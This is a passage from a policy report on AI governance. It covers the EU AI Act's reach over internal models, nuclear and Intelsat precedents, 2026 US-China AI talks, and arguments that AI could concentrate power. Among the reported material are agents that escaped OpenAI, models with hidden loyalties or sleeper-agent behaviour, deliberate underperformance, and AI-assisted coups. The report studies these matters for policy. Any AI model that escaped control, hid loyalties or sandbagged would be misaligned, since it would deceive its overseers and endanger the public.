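That argument may not apply to a model that its developer never sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act. She quotes OpenAI's report on its incident, in which an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". The Act's preamble gives her some support. It says that a company's use of its own model does not count as placing it on the market if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its next product might fail the second condition.

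Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover models used only inside a company, and tests them against both exemptions. He finds the scientific research exemption particularly complicated. A preamble guides courts but can't create a duty on its own, so the Commission's case looks strongest for models that are also on sale in Europe and weakest for those that only researchers ever used. OpenAI could also argue that a penalty can't apply retroactively, since it disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

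If courts read the exemptions broadly, the Act will not cover the period when developers use their strongest models with the fewest safeguards. The Commission could not correct this with a delegated act or a new code, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again.

### Too rigid, or Europe's only influence?

The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2025 that the Act would be hard to amend and might prematurely lock European institutions into rules that don't suit the way AI develops. The omnibus has since weakened the claim that the Act is hard to amend, and the Commission can change the compute threshold in months. The concern about lock-in is stronger when it comes to the law's scope. The Centre points out that defence, labour-market disruption and the concentration of power mostly fall outside the Act. Adding them would take more than a technical update, and governments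 have deliberately kept control of defence.

*Testbed Europe* raises the opposite complaint, that constant experimentation makes the Act's rules less stable. Companies that had spent money preparing for August 2026 have reason to agree. But the Act can be flexible without being erratic, because a predictable way of changing the threshold would cause these companies much less trouble than another rushed amendment.

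Supporters of binding law argue that Europe has no other way to influence developers based abroad. Meta's refusal to sign the code and the AI Office's experience with the documents it received from OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that voluntary rules are not enough. Europe does have some other influence, since the Dutch government can block exports of the machines that make advanced chips, but that power is too blunt for most purposes. It would be absurd to stop a shipment of lithography machines because a developer had filed a poor risk assessment, whereas a fine or an order to fix the problem could be proportionate.

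The Act's influence depends on developers wanting to sell in Europe. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't make a company offer one or stop the American government from withdrawing one. Keeping out a leading model would also hurt the European businesses that use it, unless they had a good substitute. The planned gigafactories might help provide a substitute, but not soon enough for the first cases.

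American retaliation is a more immediate concern. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape enforcement for years. That period ends in early February 2027, so if the Commission opens its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, developers will judge partly from those decisions whether it is willing to use its powers.

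## International control: the nuclear plan of 1946, Intelsat, and the talks of 2026

The EU's AI Act applies only to developers who want to sell in Europe. If a laboratory builds and uses a model in its own country, other governments can set terms for it only with that country's agreement. The United States has twice proposed international ownership of a powerful new technology, first atomic energy in 1946 and then communications satellites in the 1960s. In 2026, the American and Chinese governments held talks on AI with much more modest aims.

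### An international owner for the atom

The United Nations General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on atomic energy. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and by the middle of that year it had about nine.

Two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, led the work on a proposal. Their report of March 1946, which owed much to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium ore and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries would keep the work that looked safe, such as making medical isotopes and running small research reactors. The report rejected letting each country run its own nuclear industry under inspection, because the same mines and plants can supply power stations or bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what their owners intended.

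International ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If no country may run an enrichment plant, any national plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. The international authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its own soil would know that its rivals could do the same. And because the authority would develop the technology as well as police it, it could hire good scientists. An agency that only inspected would probably attract weaker ones and fall behind.

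The boundary between safe and dangerous work was technically weak because it depended partly on "denaturing", or mixing nuclear fuel with other isotopes to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing gave less protection than the report's readers first assumed, though under the report's plan the authority was to move the boundary as knowledge grew.

### The veto and the order of disarmament

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the UN commission on June 14, 1946. He added a demand for swift punishment of violators and insisted that permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape it. Acheson thought this would antagonise the Soviet Union for little gain, because nobody could punish a great power without a war, whatever the voting rules.

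The two governments also disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, international control would come in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system worked. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and discuss control separately, with the veto intact.

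Either order of steps left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs and a large say in deciding when controls were good enough. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Trust became harder that summer, when the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July and Truman signed a law in August that kept atomic secrets even from Britain.

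On December 30, 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had little effect because the plan needed a treaty that the Soviet Union would sign. Softer terms might not have won Soviet agreement, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and spies had given his scientists the design of the American plutonium bomb.

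The first Soviet test, on August 29, 1949, ended a period of about three years in which the United States could offer to give up its monopoly on the bomb if the Soviet Union never built one. Afterwards both countries would have had to disarm, and inspectors would have had to account for everything the two had already produced. That is much harder than monitoring enrichment plants, which are enormous, because the plutonium in a bomb is about the size of an orange. In May 1955 the Soviet Union acknowledged in a disarmament proposal that a government could hide weapons from any inspection.

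AI now has features of both periods. A frontier data centre is hard to hide, as the bomb plants were, but a copy of a model's weights is easier to hide than plutonium. An international authority could take over future training if its members could verify the limits on training, but it could not collect the weights people have already downloaded.

### The treaty with a fixed date

After failing to abolish atomic weapons, governments tried to limit who had them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by just over two years. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check a country's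 records against the material at its plants. The five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline and no inspector checks their progress.

The treaty's cutoff date has stayed the same even though India exploded a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons too. None of these countries can belong to the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state. To join, India would have to give up its arsenal, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. Changing the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of members, including all five recognised nuclear states and every member of the agency's board.

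The treaty gave its members one serious opportunity to revise it. After 25 years, they had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing the five to disarm, since they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. Members still hold a review conference every five years, but it can't change the text.

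Inspection proved easier to improve. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites it had never declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Adopting it is voluntary, so nobody had to amend the treaty, but the countries with the most to hide can refuse it.

Critics of the cutoff date should have to name a better arrangement, which is the standard Liebowitz and Margolis set. A movable date would probably be worse, because it would reward countries for testing a bomb before the next deadline. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though the treaty is only one of the reasons. Extending the treaty for a fixed period in 1995 is a more plausible improvement, since it would have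 kept both the cutoff date and some pressure on the five nuclear states the treaty recognizes.

A cutoff date would fit AI badly. Instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, so it is clear whether one happened by a given day. Nobody could say on which day a developer first had a dangerous model, and a model that put its maker on the list one year might be ordinary two years later.

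### Intelsat's temporary terms

The countries that founded Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, made their first terms temporary. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. The telephone company AT&T planned one that would have served mainly the profitable routes between rich countries. The American government wanted to reach poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations.

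In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they received a share of the earnings, free access to the technical data and a chance for their companies to win contracts if they were competitive on price and quality. COMSAT managed the system.

A country's votes depended on its expected use, which officials estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the agreement lists it as 61%, with 30.5% for the Europeans and 8.5% for Canada, Australia and Japan together. The higher figure also fits the rule for new members, who could receive at most 17% of the votes in total. The founders' shares would shrink in proportion, to no less than 83% of their original size. A 61% share would therefore never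 fall below 50.6%, so the United States could always block a decision, while a 60.1% share could have fallen just below half.

On fourteen kinds of important decision, however, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For contracts, budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but could not stop them if the United States won over all three countries. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

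The Europeans accepted American control partly because they lacked the technology to build a rival system. They also expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen their position when the parties negotiated the permanent terms. The United States wanted influence while the main design decisions were still open, and used it to choose geostationary satellites over the lower-orbiting satellites that AT&T preferred. Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

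The interim agreements required the committee of members to report on the options for permanent terms and the United States to convene a conference, which opened in February 1969. The 1964 agreement had aimed for permanent terms by January 1970, but they took effect only in February 1973. The delay suited the United States, whose negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

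The permanent terms capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat, with a transition until 1979. Members could also set up regional satellite systems under an agreed procedure, which the interim terms had not allowed. The dominant country thus gave up control of a working system roughly as planned, partly because of the renegotiation clause and partly because it needed partners. Other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and a system that looked imposed would have been poor propaganda.

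Intelsat also had little to verify. Telephone records showed how much each member used the system, and a rival could hardly launch a satellite unnoticed.

### An Intelsat for artificial general intelligence

Hadshar and MacAskill suggest Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant thinking tasks. They prefer it in some respects to the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Governments also set up Intelsat quickly. The United States went from its 1962 law to a signed agreement in two years by starting with a few allies and leaving the hardest disagreements for later. They don't claim that a joint AGI project is desirable, only that Intelsat shows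 one feasible form for it.

MacAskill went further in a follow-up, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that had a monopoly on developing AGI and made the leading country less likely to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found it, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. He also wants the founders to avoid locking in major decisions where they can.

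The comparison is weakest on the monopoly, because Intelsat did not have to stop anyone from building satellites. The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small. An AGI project with a monopoly would have to stop Chinese laboratories, which already build strong models. Its members would be asking a rival to give up its programme and trust a body they controlled, the same problem that defeated Baruch. Hadshar and MacAskill recognise that including China could reduce the risk of a race or a war, but they expect a small group of allies to agree faster.

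Military use creates a second difficulty. The armed forces ran their own classified satellites, so Intelsat could remain mostly commercial. But a single AI model may plan a business, find flaws in software and help choose military targets, so a member that shared the technology for one purpose would share it for the others. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a few founding countries, perhaps the five English-speaking ones that already share intelligence with each other.

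The sums are also much larger now. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's prices. Anthropic alone has committed to spend some 450 times that sum on compute. Governments paid for much of the early satellite research and owned all the rockets, whereas private companies own most AI chips and could demand a great deal to join.

The United States depends more on its allies this time, because the Netherlands and Taiwan supply machines and chips that it can't yet replace. Hadshar and MacAskill think this makes a deal more attractive to the United States, though it may also slow negotiations because the allies could hold out for better terms.

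Planned renegotiation would be the most useful feature of Intelsat to copy and possibly the hardest to keep. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading country's advantage may grow during the interim period, and its AI might also help it manage without its partners. The allies would then have little to bargain with at a later conference. The founders could reduce this danger by tying the conference to a level of AI ability as well as a date, and by making the leader's extra votes expire if the talks failed. Intelsat's interim terms instead continued, which rewarded the member with the least reason to hurry.

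### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after Trump succeeded Biden, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from the summer of 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

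Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. In public, though, Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department).

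The summit produced a short paragraph on AI, which is the seventh point in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again in November, and to create "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version, which is almost the same but uses the term "Super Intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had reached no formal agreement on AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the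 US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the leaders met again, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one.

The channel carries only what the sender chooses to send, so it provides no verification. A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its escaped agents had done, so until then American officials would have had no warning to pass on. They might also hesitate to send one, because describing what a model did reveals what it can do.

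Even so, the channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was an attack. A message calling it an accident would not be proof, but they might believe it if earlier messages had turned out to be true. The two governments can improve such an arrangement without amending a treaty, but either can also drop it without notice, as the fate of the Geneva talks suggests.

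### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent set a larger agenda on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They still disagreed publicly about international rules that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

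The most specific result came from a CNBC interview on November 20, in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes. He also put it more narrowly, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the second would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave every later choice to machines.

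Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be extremely difficult to verify even with detailed terms. An inspector can measure uranium, but the software in a drone may look the same whether an officer studies each target for ten minutes or approves a list in two seconds. If the leaders turn the understanding into orders, it could still influence how each army trains and organises its forces. Trump's Defense Department had refused to accept a similar limit in its contract with Anthropic, so American officers might reasonably be unsure what the president had committed them to.

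Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its new rule on chips for overseas data centres. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, and he may be right, since neither government wants a war to start without anyone ordering it. But Xi had wanted looser chip controls, according to Roytburg, and the United States tightened them. In 1946 Baruch offered something valuable in exchange for inspection, while in 2026 neither government publicly offered the other anything comparable. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

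### Who can test a model, and who can act

The Asia Society thinks mistrust explains only part of the difficulty. Before the September talks began, its briefing described an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where power lies mostly with bodies that can't test frontier models rather than with those that know most about testing them.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | The Commerce Department's testing centre; the National Nuclear Security Administration, for nuclear risks | Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
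| Cyber security and intelligence | The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director | The ministries of state security and public security |
| Power over companies | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The Cyberspace Administration; the industry ministry; the planning commission |
| Talking to the other side | The Treasury and the State Department | He Lifeng; the foreign and commerce ministries |

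Neither of the American testing bodies has general power over AI companies. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models on classified systems since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The National Security Agency has both political weight and technical skill, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for early talks with China.

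In China, the Cyberspace Administration must approve generative AI services before the public can use them. No American agency ordinarily has that much power over releases, but the administration mainly works on online information, algorithms and data security. The nearest equivalent to a national testing institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions, several of which test models, though the association itself does not. The Beijing Academy is on an American trade blacklist, which could complicate its part in any exchange. China's foreign ministry can discuss principles but can't direct the security ministries or the army.

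How much this matters depends on what the governments want to agree on. Biden and Xi needed no test results to affirm human control of nuclear weapons, and an incident channel mainly needs duty officers and companies that report promptly. But if the two governments promised to hold back models above a certain level of hacking ability, they would have to measure that ability in the same way and accept each other's results. The NSA's threshold is classified, so American officials could not tell their Chinese counterparts what it is. Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful assessment requires access to the model itself, which many in Washington would see as a request for American technology.

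The Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on staffing them with generalists who lacked technical capacity or authority over AI. The change of president probably mattered too, since Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI. But the testing centre and the nuclear agency's tests survived, which gives the Asia Society's view some support. Its advice to start with risks that both governments already recognise is also useful. It considers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse perhaps the easiest place to start, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to gain such abilities. A Chinese framework from September 2025 lists these dangers and the loss of control over AI, so officials have a text to compare with American ones.

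Bessent and He, who led the first session, are also their countries' trade negotiators. They have access to their presidents, which the testing institutes lack, but Bessent has a small staff and the Treasury has little experience with AI. Adding testers to both delegations would be an easy improvement, and would give the talks some members who might stay in their jobs when the politicians change.

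### The UN's panel and the Security Council

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that include countries without a frontier developer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and summarise existing research in a yearly report. Governments discuss the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which plans to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States among the two opposed.

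The panel can't inspect laboratories or demand documents, so it can check developers' claims only against published research. It may still help governments that have few experts, including many of the African governments that Iluobe and Selvan studied. The General Assembly can change the panel's task by another vote, in which no country has a veto. Governments can more easily accept this arrangement for a body that can't bind them.

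Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, told the Security Council on September 23 that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". At the same session, according to Roytburg, Amodei proposed a sequence for international agreements. Countries would start with something all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with the alert system, which requires the least of them, and have announced no plan for verification.

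Others at the session worried more about who would control the rules. Roytburg reported that Pakistan objected to any safety rules that would keep technology from other countries. Pakistan is a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organisation that started in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told the council that his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend the company against OpenAI's escaped agents. The models' safeguards blocked the staff, so they used an open-weight model from China.

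## The argument that AI could put power in very few hands

In every case so far, power over AI was divided. A court could overrule a minister, a supplier could turn away a customer, and a government could decline to sign a treaty. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could end this division. Stead and Hobbs call power concentration extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group gain power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. An ordinary dictatorship doesn't qualify, because its own officers, a rival state or a revolt can still bring it down.

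Power is far less concentrated than this today. No company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The United States, the largest economy, earns about a quarter.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

A ruler needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to administer them, and workers to pay taxes. Any of them can refuse or work slowly. In August 1991, the men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev had tanks in Moscow, but the units they counted on to storm the Russian parliament held back, and the coup collapsed within three days.

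Chief executives depend on people too. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, a threat that would have been empty if AI could have done their jobs. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs a project or company that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable.

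Political scientists often model a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer backs the side he expects the others to back. A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration*, by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, applies this model to AI. Democracies prevent coups through professional norms, a shared sense of who the legitimate ruler is, and many separate offices that can block a decision. Each of these defences depends on a plotter needing many people's help. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, the plotter would have far fewer people to persuade.

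Dictators depend on subordinates who could overthrow them. A brilliant general is well placed to lead a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes two ways he and the security expert Bruce Schneier think AI could free autocrats from this trade-off. AI could monitor subordinates without relying on informants who have their own interests, for instance by flagging a change in a local official's spending or meetings. It could also replace subordinates. Governments can already do some of this monitoring, but no army can yet replace most of its soldiers with AI.

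AI also helps the opponents of such regimes. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI gives activists new ways to organise and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. How long this balance lasts depends partly on whether citizens can keep using tools about as good as their government's.

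### Three ways AI could help a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could seize control of a country, even an established democracy. It assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It identifies three risk factors: AI openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest models.

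Military AI could be made openly loyal to a head of state for legitimate reasons, since a head of state is often commander-in-chief. If engineers hurriedly train a combat robot to obey both the law and the president without deciding which comes first, it may carry out an illegal order that many soldiers would refuse. Writing a better rule is hard, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. Armies may also resist a better rule, because a robot that can refuse illegal orders will sometimes refuse legal ones. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised a milder form of this issue, because Hegseth would not let a supplier rule out lawful uses.

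An AI with hidden loyalties would behave like a spy. A chief executive who had replaced most of the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually run an army's drones. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. According to Forethought, such deception was basic and easy to discover in 2025, and it took too much technical work for anyone to slip it easily into a prominent model unnoticed. More capable AI could do that work itself and hide the result better. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines the loyal systems manipulating public debate and helping to bring about government-ordered mergers that remove the company's rivals.

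Exclusive access matters because AI could supply so much labour. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading project might run one to ten billion copies of a human-level AI, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Each would work around the clock, about five times the hours of a human employee, so the project would have the labour of 5 to 50 billion people, compared with a human workforce of under 4 billion. Rising costs or a government merger of the laboratories could leave very few such projects. Within one, a chief executive could cite productivity or security to demand unrestricted access to a model that most employees were not allowed to use.

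Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. Openly loyal AI can build hidden loyalties into its successors. Someone with exclusive access to a superhuman adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. And a secretly loyal model can deliberately underperform for everyone except its master, who then has exclusive access to its full abilities.

If an army already uses autonomous weapons, a plotter could exploit a flawed chain of command, activate hidden loyalties or hack the machines, according to *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). Otherwise the plotter would have to build a force in secret, which looks much harder. The plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other units from intervening. The paper also suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might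 do best to start with a coup in whichever country led in AI.

Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on incentives and on abilities that AI may soon have. The incentives are plausible, because leaders already want obedient staff. But hidden loyalties might not survive a serious inspection, since better AI will also help the inspectors.

### Losing influence without a coup

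People might also lose their influence without anyone planning to take it or breaking a law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part. Once AI does a job better or more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers loses business to one that doesn't, and ministries and armies face similar pressure. Citizens could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

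AI could concentrate power partly by changing how governments are funded. Workers currently receive about 55% of national income, according to the LessWrong post, and governments tax much of it. If that share fell and AI profits funded the state instead, its leaders would have less to gain from healthy, educated and contented citizens. Oil states already rely on oil revenue in this way, and most have a poor political record. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that the strength of a country's institutions when the money arrives matters a great deal.

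Rose Hadshar, who also worked on the Intelsat study, described a comfortable version of this future in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone hears. People might find this hard to notice, because they would rely on AI advisers that subtly favoured the companies that made them. The LessWrong post cites a British government study in which AI models were more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers.

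Pensioners are a partial counterexample to this argument. They do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. A majority that lived on payments funded by taxes on AI profits could use its votes in the same way, as long as elections remained honest and the winners could still give orders to AI companies. The argument is therefore strongest if automation extends to the police, the army and the civil service as well as the economy, because officials could then ignore an election result without anyone's cooperation.

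The oligarchs Hadshar describes would fit the definition of extreme power concentration. Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader danger that a law against coups would not prevent, in which competition drives the outcome and perhaps no human is in charge.

### How Torges arrives at 23%

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay published by Forethought, Torges (2026) tries to estimate the probability of deliberate seizures of power. He sees about a 23% chance of a future in which fewer than 25 people can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove them. He includes cases in which the group sets the goals of the AI systems that run the world and then steps back, but excludes gradual disempowerment.

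The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment in time, so that AI reliably obeys whoever controls it. If superintelligence is 80% likely, and alignment has a 50% chance of being solved if it arrives, the overall risk from these routes is about 9%. Coups using badly aligned AI would add to this risk. Forethought warns in its coup study that a plotter might seize power with AI that only seemed obedient, then lose power to it.

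Torges starts from three kinds of leader: the head of the most advanced autocracy, the head of the most advanced democracy, and the head of a leading AI company. He works out how each might take control alone or in a coalition of fewer than 25 people, lists the obstacles, and gives each route a range of probabilities.

Torges gives a 2% to 10% chance to one of the two most likely routes to concentrated power, in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. The autocracy's leader already faces few checks at home but would have to catch up with the democracies, perhaps by stealing model weights, sabotaging rivals, adopting AI faster in the army, or investing on a huge scale. Export controls and better security make this harder. Torges thinks autocracies would do better if superintelligence took a long time to arrive, because high savings and industrial capacity would then matter more.

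An autocracy, or any other country, might also outgrow everyone else. Economists sometimes discuss growth of 30% a year for a largely automated economy. A country that began with a quarter of the world's output and grew at that rate, while the rest grew at 3%, would match all the others combined in about five years and have 99% of the total in about 25. This would happen only if no other country got the technology in that time, which is hard to believe unless the leading country actively kept it from them.

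The other major route is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Each needs the other because the politician commands the army and the police, while the company has the models. Torges adds a route that the coup study did not cover, in which the leaders of the most powerful states agree to share control. Such a deal would turn the international cooperation many people hope for into a cartel of two or three governments.

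Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. That leaves about 15 points, or nearly two-thirds of the total risk, for routes that include a head of government. Torges rates the company-only routes lower mainly because a company's own government can notice the company growing stronger and step in.

Torges added the midpoints of the ranges to get his total, so the autocracy route, at 2% to 10%, contributes 6 points. For a range this wide, the ordinary midpoint leans towards the high end. The geometric mean, which suits guesses that span a factor of five, would contribute about 4.5. Torges accepts that the total could reasonably be a few points lower, and thinks rarer routes might raise it to around 25%.

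The estimates for nearly every route depend on the roughly 70% chance that a country achieves a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to defeat or dominate everyone else. Torges says he is fairly uncertain about this number. Lowering it to 35% would cut the total roughly in half, to about 12%.

He set the ranges using gut estimates and a simple model. The model's inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates, so it can make his guesses consistent without making them right. The total is therefore largely one author's judgement, and another careful person could defend 5% or 40%. His list of routes is more useful than the total because a critic can point to the step that looks wrong.

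### Could a company overpower its own government?

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries more about companies than Torges's estimates would suggest. Her argument starts with the need to use AI for defence. As AI finds more flaws in software, developers need AI to repair them. If intelligent drones can hunt people down, the police may need drones too. Eventually every country's army would depend on AI for protection against everyone else's AI.

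The leading companies are now within a few months of each other. Cotra argues that a lead of a few months could be a much larger advantage once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's ability doubles every year. A company three months ahead then has a model about 19% better than its rival's. If ability doubles every two weeks, three months is six and a half doublings, and the leader's model is about ninety times better.

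A company with such a lead could sell its AI to the government. The police and army would then depend on that AI, even for protection against it. If the models were loyal to the company's chief executive, the state would in effect be employing the executive's agents everywhere. Or the company could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the army.

In both examples the rival reaches the leading company's present level three months later, so the leader would still have only three months to turn its advantage into control or to hold the rival back. Hacking could be fast enough, but building a drone army probably wouldn't be, since factories and tests take time even when the designs are perfect.

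Cotra and Torges disagree less about how large a lead could become than their conclusions suggest. Torges already assumes, in giving his 70% probability, that one country could pull far ahead of all the others. Cotra applies similar reasoning to a company and its own state, but gives no overall probability.

The speed of AI progress matters more, because it changes who is most dangerous. A sudden leap gives officials little time to react and favours whichever company makes it. Slow progress favours states, which have the factories, the tax revenue and the time to pass laws. Experts disagree about which to expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil estimates about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo estimates more than 50%. Both think even the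 lower figure is high enough that the world needs a plan.

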